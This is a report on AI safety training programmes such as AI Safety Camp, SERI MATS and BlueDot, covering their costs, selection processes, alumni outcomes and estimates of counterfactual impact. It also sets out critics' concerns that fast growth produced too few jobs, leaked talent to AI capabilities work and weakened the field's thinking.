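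AI Safety Camp began in 2018, before SERI MATS, and its sixth edition ran online from January to May 2022. *Applications for AI Safety Camp 2022 Now Open!* (2021) invited people who were already convinced that alignment mattered but did not yet feel confident choosing a research problem. Participants would work for one hour on a normal weekday and seven hours on a weekend "sprint day". The camp also included talks about the field and how to find a job or funding in it.

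The announcement named John Wentworth, Beth Barnes, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Kokotajlo among the mentors. The first three also mentored for SERI MATS that summer, so the two programmes were competing for their time.

AI Safety Camp's organisers received 229 applications to join teams. They probably had room for about one in seven, since Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (2024) tracked 101 participants across the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, or about 34 per camp.

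| | SERI MATS, summer 2022 | AI Safety Camp, early 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Five weeks part-time, then eight weeks of intensive research | About five months part-time |
| Place | Online, then Berkeley | Online |
| Pay | $22,000 in total, plus housing and office space | $1,000 per team member in a later full budget |
| Selection | Each mentor's questions, then a trial with the mentor | Application to a particular project, some with no required skills |
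| Research idea | Usually from the mentor's agenda | A problem proposed by a mentor, which a team then worked on |

SERI MATS cost far more per person than AI Safety Camp. Open Philanthropy's two awards for the third SERI MATS cohort work out at about $62,000 per scholar. The camp's organisers later proposed a full budget of $313,000 for 160 people, or about $2,000 each. But a camp team did about a hundred hours of work, while a winter scholar in Berkeley was due to do 320.

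Lower costs and looser entry requirements allowed for unusual projects. Farlow, Rush and Ceruti (2022), with Kokotajlo as their coach, looked for lessons for alignment in memetics, the study of how ideas spread by imitation. They said they were not AI safety experts. Other teams wrote about modularity in neural networks and about an image-generating network that hid information, according to LessWrong's *AI Safety Camp*.

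Kokotajlo also proposed a tabletop role-playing game about an AI takeover. One person who worked on it was a 61-year-old novelist with a PhD in AI, who joined mainly to learn and to meet people in the field. He left feeling he knew less about alignment than he had thought, which he took as a sign that he had learned a lot. He planned to use the material in his next novel. SERI MATS probably would not have accepted him, because it looked for people set on a career in alignment research.

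### What was the camp good for?

The independent alignment researcher Charlie Steiner interviewed a sample of participants and mentors from earlier camps and, in *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* (2022), estimated how much of the camp's value came from each of its uses. Before the interviews, he would have attributed 35% to signalling (showing future employers what participants could do), 25% to the research itself and 15% to learning. Afterwards, he attributed 35% to testing whether alignment research suited someone, 30% to signalling and 15% to the research. Participants had chosen projects they cared about, but they often most valued what they had learned about themselves. The percentages are one person's impressions.

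Some participants found that they did not want to do alignment research, which Steiner counted as a success. Most left more convinced that they could contribute. He cautioned that people who apply to a research camp are already becoming more involved in the field, so some of that confidence might have developed without the camp.

Mentors mattered much less than he had expected. Most put in few hours, so the teams made their own decisions and the mentors gave occasional advice and commented on the final report. This is consistent with the SERI MATS organisers' view that close supervision was the best way to learn, since it shows that mentors add little when they don't supervise closely.

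Participants also tended to think they would prefer working online, though they had not tried both formats. Steiner saw this as a strong argument for remote projects, given how much cheaper they were. He thought the short, fixed length suited engineering work better than conceptual work, which often involves weeks without progress.

He estimated that more than 2,000 people wanted to try alignment research at about the camp's level, based on a guess that only 10 to 20% of them had the time and motivation to apply. That would leave room for one more identical camp, or about four programmes with slightly different audiences. The estimate depends almost entirely on the guess, but it suggests that demand was several times what the camp and SERI MATS together could meet.

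Remmelt Ellen, the camp's coordinator, replied that Steiner's weights matched his own impression of the first five camps. He said that meeting other aspiring researchers had mattered a great deal to some alumni's careers, but that he did not know how to separate this from the other benefits. He agreed that past camps' research had been less valuable than the chance to test one's fit, but argued that people only learned to do useful research by seriously attempting it together.

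Steiner had not interviewed anyone from the 2022 camp, the first in which mentors proposed the projects. In earlier camps, teams chose their own topics and then looked for a mentor, and most never found a suitable one. Ellen described the results of the change as mixed. About three mentors were a little negative about the experience, and three others were positive, some of them very positive. At least half the teams ended up exploring something other than what their mentor had planned.

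Steiner had also considered whether the camp should grade participants, which might help employers choose between them, but thought it would cause more trouble than it was worth. Ellen said the organisers had discussed and rejected the idea in the camp's early days, because people who felt watched might compete over whose work looked best. SERI MATS accepted some of that risk when it made entry to Berkeley depend on a trial.

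### How the two programmes grew

SERI MATS relaxed one of its filters in the summer 2023 cohort, when scholars who finished the online training moved on to the research phase by default. The programme has since become independent and much larger. Its main phase now lasts 10 to 12 weeks in Berkeley or London, and scholars can apply for a further 6 to 12 months of funded research. The programme covers policy, computer security and biosecurity as well as technical work.

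About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026 and about 120 received offers, according to a MATS analysis of the selection process. A typical cohort now has around 100 mentors, far more per scholar than in 2022. In the first round of selection, which mentors used to do, a language model removes applicants who clearly fall short and grades the rest against set criteria. About 600 then apply to particular mentors, who rank them. Applicants may not use language models to write their answers unless a form explicitly allows it.

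By July 2022, AI Safety Camp had received about $600,000, nearly half of it from the FTX Future Fund, according to the EA Forum's *AI Safety Camp*. After FTX collapsed, the organisers froze $255,000 in case the bankruptcy estate demanded it back. Their operations coordinator left, and the two remaining organisers ran the ninth camp as volunteers. In January 2024 they warned that it might be the last.

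They had not applied to Open Philanthropy's regular grant programmes, which they thought favoured university courses and highly selective schemes. Open Philanthropy had also turned down a brief request to replace the FTX money. A grant evaluator at another funder told them he was not very interested in most of their projects.

From 2023, AI Safety Camp worked around the shortage of mentors by recruiting "research leads", often little-known people, who supplied a project, chose a team and worked alongside it. This let the camp grow without competing for well-known researchers, but it made the quality of each project depend heavily on its lead. The volunteers who reviewed proposals were short of time and rejected only a fifth of those in their main research area and a third of those aimed at restricting AI development.

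The ninth camp was the largest up to then, with 159 participants and two staff, according to AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* (2024). Donors gave just enough to pay the two organisers for one more camp, which ran from January to April 2025. One team at the tenth camp found that GPT-2 relies heavily on punctuation when processing text, and another spent three months handing out flyers about AI risk in San Francisco (AI Safety Camp, 2025). The organisers then invited people to lead projects at an eleventh camp, from January to April 2026.

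## Did the programmes add researchers to the field, and did fast growth do harm?

Many people who took part in the reading course, SERI MATS or AI Safety Camp now work in AI safety, but they may have done so without the programmes, since people who apply for a course on alignment are already interested in it and the field was hiring. The important measure is a programme's counterfactual effect, the difference it made compared with what its participants would have done without it. This is much harder to measure than how many participants now work in the field.

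### Where the participants went

In 2024 BlueDot Impact traced the 342 people it had offered places on its 2022 alignment course. Staff judged from applications and CVs that 18 of them (5%) had been working on AI safety at the start. After surveying alumni and searching LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blogs, they concluded that 123 now worked on it roughly full time, which is 36% (BlueDot reports 37%).

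The course cannot have caused the whole increase of 105, because the field was growing quickly and some of these people would have joined it anyway. BlueDot also classified people itself, looking for any sign of work motivated by AI safety. That test is probably looser than the one used for the field-wide counts, since 105 people would have been a quarter of the entire field in 2022. BlueDot did not include the 108 applicants who received no offer. A comparison with them would have helped, even though they were presumably weaker on average.

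MATS surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts, from the 2021 trial to summer 2023, so only two of the four belong to the 2022 expansion. Of the 72 who replied, 49% had a job or internship in alignment or in AI control, which tries to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they have the wrong goals. Another 29% were doing alignment research independently, bringing the total to 78%. One respondent (1.4%) worked on AI capabilities, which means making AI more powerful.

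But the 72 respondents were only 46% of the roughly 157 alumni. The share doing alignment work, 78% among respondents, would be about 36% of all alumni if none of the other 85 did such work and 90% if all of them did. The true share is probably well above 36%, because many busy researchers ignore surveys, but alumni who had left the field had less reason to reply. "Independent research" could also describe anything from a well-funded project to a gap between jobs. One respondent had been applying for AI safety positions for years and found living on short-term grants too stressful.

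More recently, MATS has said that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. Another survey, in 2025, had 123 respondents, but MATS warns that they skew towards engaged and successful alumni and treats the results as an upper bound. The survey's breakdown by cohort starts in summer 2023, so it doesn't cover 2022. It also lists 94% of respondents from the latest cohort as working at an AI safety organisation and 100% as working at a leading AI company, which makes the categories hard to interpret.

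### Who would have got there anyway?

BlueDot sorted its 105 newcomers by what they had written in their applications. Eighty-five already wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans to do so, and BlueDot credits the course with helping them find good roles sooner. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plan. BlueDot believes that most of these 20 would not be in the field without the course, though in its conclusion it makes this claim about all of them. The 20 are about 6% of the people offered places.

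Even that number depends on a guess. Somebody with no interest in an AI safety career in January 2022 might easily have become interested by 2024, because ChatGPT came out in between and made AI an everyday topic.

Holton and Yagudin reached a similar figure for AI Safety Camp in the Arb Research assessment. They checked the publications of 101 participants they had tracked from the 2022 camp and the two before it. Twenty-one had published nothing on AI beforehand and had since published something other than their camp project or its follow-ups. After removing everyone with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, they were left with eight people (7.9%) who had plausibly changed direction because of the camp. One of them, Fabien Roger, went on to Redwood Research. Their final estimate was 5 to 10%, with 70% confidence.

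Their survey supports a wider range, from about 1.6% to 17%. Four of 24 respondents (17%) called the camp pivotal, but about 249 people had attended the camps. If the camp was pivotal for none of the people who didn't reply, the rate is about 1.6%.

The camp's organisers commissioned this assessment. Both of Arb's directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, were camp alumni with friends in the community, and they and the organisers commented on it before publication. Sam Holton carried out the investigation independently and had expected to find almost nobody whose path had really changed. Still, Leech was one of the four or five respondents who called the camp pivotal (the assessment gives both numbers), and the assessment presents him as a typical researcher produced by the camp.

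MATS has no comparable estimate, only its alumni's opinions. Of those asked about their publications, 78% said the work "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, though "possibly" is a weak claim. One respondent said they would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS, and was less than 70% sure that the change was for the better.

The alumni's answers bear on the programme's premise that talented people lacked mentors, peers and money. Of the alumni, 82% described their fellow scholars as a significant part of the programme's value or the most valuable part, while 72% said the same of mentorship. Money mattered less to at least some alumni than the organisers had assumed, since 30% said they would have come without any stipend.

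In 2023 Open Philanthropy repeated its survey of what had led people to their work. Asya Bergal, in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, reports the answers of 329 people working on global catastrophic risks or likely to do so. When asked for their four most important influences, 25% named a university group unprompted. Only six people named SERI MATS, and five named the online AGISF course.

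The survey came too early to be a fair test of the two newer programmes, which look bad in its results. Many respondents must have chosen their careers before either programme existed, whereas EA student groups had been around for years. For the same reason, the 25% is weak evidence about groups like HAIST and MAIA, which were about a year old. The survey also left out people who had attended a student group and then done something else entirely.

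### What did a new researcher cost?

The 2022 reading course cost £150,000, or roughly £1,400 for each of the 105 added workers and £7,500 for each of the 20 whose careers BlueDot credits to it. If "most of the 20" means only eleven, the cost per career rises to nearly £14,000. These costs are low even if the counts are quite optimistic.

AI Safety Camp had proposed budgets of $60,000 to $300,000 a year. Assuming about 100 participants, Holton and Yagudin calculated a cost of $6,000 to $60,000 per new researcher, and chose $12,000 to $30,000 as the middle of the range. At the survey's 1.6% rate, the cost per new researcher would be about $38,000 to $188,000. They also applied a success rate from camps of about 34 people to much larger ones, where research leads had replaced the mentors.

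The winter 2022 cohort of SERI MATS cost about $62,000 per scholar. That works out to around $80,000 per alumnus doing alignment work if the survey's 78% holds for everyone, or around $170,000 if the true share is 36%. Both estimates include scholars who would have done such work anyway.

These prices are a poor basis for ranking the programmes, because the programmes cover different stages of the talent pipeline. Ryan Kidd, for example, took the first AGISF course, then joined the SERI MATS pilot, and has co-led MATS since late 2022. Holton and Yagudin add that the return on training depends on who pays researchers afterwards. If a university or company pays a new researcher's salary, the training's funder gets all the later research for the price of the training. If the same funder also has to pay the salary, it must give up some other project, and when money is the bottleneck, training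 more people achieves nothing.

The Center for AI Safety tried to put student programmes on a common scale in *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023). Its unit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY: a year of present-day work by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making models resist inputs designed to fool them. For each participant, the model calculates

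QARYs = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (labour × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

once with the programme and once without it, and takes the difference. Scientist-equivalence is a weight for the type of job. A professor counts as ten scientists, and an engineer or PhD student as a tenth of one.

In a simple example, ten undergraduates each have a 2% chance of becoming scientists, and the programme moves their 58 working years from irrelevant topics to relevant ones. Each gains 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, so the programme produces 11.6. At a cost of $200,000, that is 58 per million dollars. The full model gives these results:

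| Programme | Cost | QARYs added | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course in machine learning safety | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Funding one research scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Funding one PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

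The student group is a composite of groups like HAIST, MAIA and Stanford AI Alignment. It costs $7,000 per QARY, which makes it nearly as cost-effective as hiring a scientist directly. That is a demanding comparison because the model assumes that the scientist is ten times as able as average and works on a topic ten times as relevant, which is how one year of work comes to 84 QARYs.

The result depends heavily on how urgent research is. The model treats research done a year from now as 20% less valuable than research done today, so work eight years away counts for about a sixth as much. Because some of its members are already PhD students, the student group ranks first among the four student programmes if the discount is very high, and joint last if it is very low. Judgments about which topics are relevant matter even more, since two plausible views could produce answers that differ a thousandfold.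 The model also leaves out careers in governance, and the Center for AI Safety calls its inputs "first-pass guesses", many of them made after only a moment's thought. The model is useful for working out what someone would have to believe to fund a student group, but it is not evidence that HAIST or MAIA produced 50 QARYs.

### More trainees than jobs or mentors

By 2023 critics were arguing that the field was growing too fast. Kidd answered three objections on behalf of MATS in *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns*. One was that programmes were producing more aspiring researchers than there were jobs or places for further training.

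Kidd replied that alumni were creating jobs themselves. Three had already started teams or organisations, including Apollo Research, that hired other researchers, and he expected rising interest in AI to bring in more employers and funders. He also counted alumni who went back to academia or industry as successes if they did more alignment-relevant work there or built skills for a later move.

He was right that the field would grow, but even some strong candidates did not find work. Scholars in MATS's spring 2024 extension had already been selected for further funding. MATS reports that 61% of them were working full time on AI safety within five months, and that 17% had no job that December.

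The number of trainees has since grown much faster than the number of jobs. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review of the evidence on hiring, projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical research fellowships in 2026. That is about twice the number who worked in the field in 2025, though some people presumably attend more than one fellowship. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

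Mentors are still scarce too. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that the main constraint on technical organisations was a shortage of senior people to supervise juniors. Organisations therefore hired people who needed almost no supervision, and preferred candidates who had already worked with someone the organisation trusted. This makes fellowships valuable to the people who get in, but leaves everyone else with fewer ways to prove themselves.

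AI is making things harder for beginners. The interviewees said experienced engineers notice when an AI agent has written badly designed code, while junior engineers often accept it. The interviewees expected that within two to five years they would need fewer people for junior technical work and more people with "research taste", the ability to pick promising questions and drop bad ones without being told.

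*AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) found that only 6% of 69 advertised jobs at eight AI safety organisations were open to people early in their careers, and 46% had senior titles. The sample is small, comes from a single day in June, and leaves out the big AI companies and unadvertised jobs. But it fits with the interviews for BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, in which hiring managers most wanted people who could lead work independently.

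The field is also short of research managers, senior operations staff, grantmakers, computer security specialists and people who understand both policy and technology, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. It points out that a good research manager need not be a great researcher, and that a good head of operations may allow an organisation to hire several more researchers. Most fellowships select for research skill, so they do little to fill these jobs. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) adds chiefs of staff, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know about AI. Barnes is more encouraging about roles outside technical research, for which several employers thought one to three years of relevant experience and a short course could be enough.

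The field could still have far too few alignment researchers even if it had no room for more beginners. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* put the number of alignment researchers at about 300, compared with perhaps 100,000 people advancing AI capabilities.

The objection also applies more strongly to the 2026 intake than to the 2022 intake. Anyone who started in 2022 and stayed now has about four years of experience, which is close to what employers want. The SERI MATS organisers hoped their scholars would become mentors, and some have, but the shortage suggests there are still far too few.

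### Talent for AI capabilities

A researcher who studies neural networks to make them safe can use the same knowledge to make them more powerful. Kidd thought MATS did little harm in this way because most scholars would have worked in AI anyway. The typical scholar was already a master's or PhD student in a technical subject. MATS advertised mainly through AI safety channels, asked applicants difficult questions about safety, and paid less than an industry internship.

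He also argued that one additional typical scholar working on safety was worth five to ten typical capabilities researchers, since most of the latter did "pointless stuff like image generation". At the lower ratio, the programme would do net harm only if more than five sixths of a cohort went into capabilities. But MATS alumni who join a leading AI company are not typical capabilities researchers. If one of them sets back safety as much as five safety researchers advance it, the threshold falls to a sixth.

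The known number is much smaller than that. The main results include one such respondent. Two more alumni from the same cohorts replied too late to be included, and counting them would make it three of 74, or 4%. According to MATS, one of the three worked on Anthropic's pretraining team, which does the initial large-scale training of its models. Another worked on both alignment and pretraining there, and the third was at a start-up incubator, working on businesses meant to improve safety. There may be more such cases among the 85 alumni who did not reply.

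Oliver Habryka had a broader version of this worry, which counting job titles cannot settle. He ran Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong and a shared office in Berkeley that SERI MATS scholars used. In October 2022, before FTX collapsed, he listed his doubts in a document that Lightcone published in 2023, when it closed the office. He thought that people worried about AI risk had caused much of the progress towards AGI, and that talking about the danger had mostly made others keen to join the race. He also argued that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which the AGISF course taught as a partial solution, would make unsafe systems look safe and help companies sell them. He concluded that much field-building might be making the world worse.

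On this view, someone can do harm while working in alignment, so the 78% in the MATS survey is not reassuring. Kidd did not answer this objection, because he counted alignment work as a benefit. Habryka was right that concern about AI risk helped inspire the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic. That history is a weaker argument against training students in 2022, when those companies already existed and had no trouble attracting engineers. Habryka suspected that some of his gloom came from watching his community become more professional and less like the one he had joined.

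### Diluting the field's thinking

The third objection Kidd listed was that newcomers would defer to their mentors and weaken the field's reasoning. He said that MATS encouraged scholars to take responsibility for their projects and told them to "download but don't defer", meaning that they should learn how a mentor sees the problem without automatically adopting the mentor's view. A month into the Berkeley phase, each scholar had to write a plan explaining what danger they hoped to reduce and how their research would help. MATS also housed scholars with people from other mentors' groups so that they would hear disagreement.

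These measures are sensible, but Kidd gave no evidence that scholars deferred less because of them. The measures also reached only the few people who got into MATS. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* is about the clubs, retreats and workshops that multiplied in 2022 and 2023, where many organisers were not experts in AI safety or machine learning. The organisers wanted to get people contributing, so they had less incentive to check whether their arguments were sound. This fits the experience of the Columbia organiser who went home from a retreat convinced by arguments he could not assess.

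Habryka thought the damage had affected the researchers too. Several people he considered promising had told him they thought more clearly away from Berkeley. He believed that many people doing "AI alignment research" were mainly trying to make alignment look respectable. His colleague Ben Pace saw more careerists at the office and at events, and wished Lightcone had chosen its SERI MATS guests differently. Pace would have preferred to spend four days thinking with the candidates at a workshop and then invest in fewer of them, instead of hosting many people for two and a half months.

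A related complaint is that the field has grown mostly in work that doesn't directly address its hardest problem. A forum post titled *PSA* argues that very little of the safety community's work is a direct attempt to align superintelligent AI, though it takes no position on whether this is bad. The outcome studies can't settle the matter, because MATS asked alumni to choose a category for their own work, and Holton and Yagudin did not try to judge the quality of the research they counted.

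Kidd accepted that rapid growth carried these risks. In replies to readers, MATS said that slower, more careful research would be wiser if powerful AI were a long way off, and that shorter timelines made its own approach more important. So the disagreement is partly about how soon powerful AI will arrive. People who expect it in ten years will accept more confusion in exchange for more researchers than people who expect it in decades and have time to wait for a few exceptional people.

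Bergal, who works at the main funder, also acknowledges that such programmes can misrepresent ideas to the public, put off people who would have been sympathetic, and give power to people who make the field worse. She counts the actions of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, among the substantial negatives. Her best guess is that the good has still clearly outweighed the harm, but she describes this as an intuition, and her own team made many of the grants.
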